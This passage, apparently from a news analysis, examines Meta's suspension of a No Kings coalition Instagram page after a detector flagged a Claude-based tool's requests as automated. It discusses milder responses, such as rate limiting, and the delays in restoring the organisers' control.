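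Meta's change of explanation added to suspicions of political censorship. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. Meta did not answer, but that does not show that they had. Its second explanation is technically plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the enforcement logs, which the coalition has asked Meta to release.

If that explanation is right, the detector correctly identified the Claude tool's requests as automated. The mistake was to treat automated reading as grounds for removing a public page. Hostile accounts are rare enough that many such alerts will be false, and the number of false alerts should grow as more people use agents to browse for them, so speed alone is becoming a poor sign of bad intent.

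A milder response would have dealt with the same risk. A tool that reads too fast can burden a service or help someone copy its data, and slowing its requests limits both. Instagram could also have ended the tool's session and asked the account's owner to log in again. Neither step would have hidden the coalition's posts from its supporters. Suspension makes more sense when an account is sending out scams or a thief has just taken it over, because any delay then harms other people.

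The recovery process added to the damage. Meta said that an automated review identified the suspension as a mistake after about an hour, but the organisers could not post until more than two and a half hours after the page reappeared. The coalition asked Meta to guarantee human review within an hour for automated decisions about midterm content. Human review could catch errors that a second automated check would repeat, but in this case the automated review had already identified the mistake. The longer delay was in returning control to the organisers, so Meta would also need a time limit for that step.
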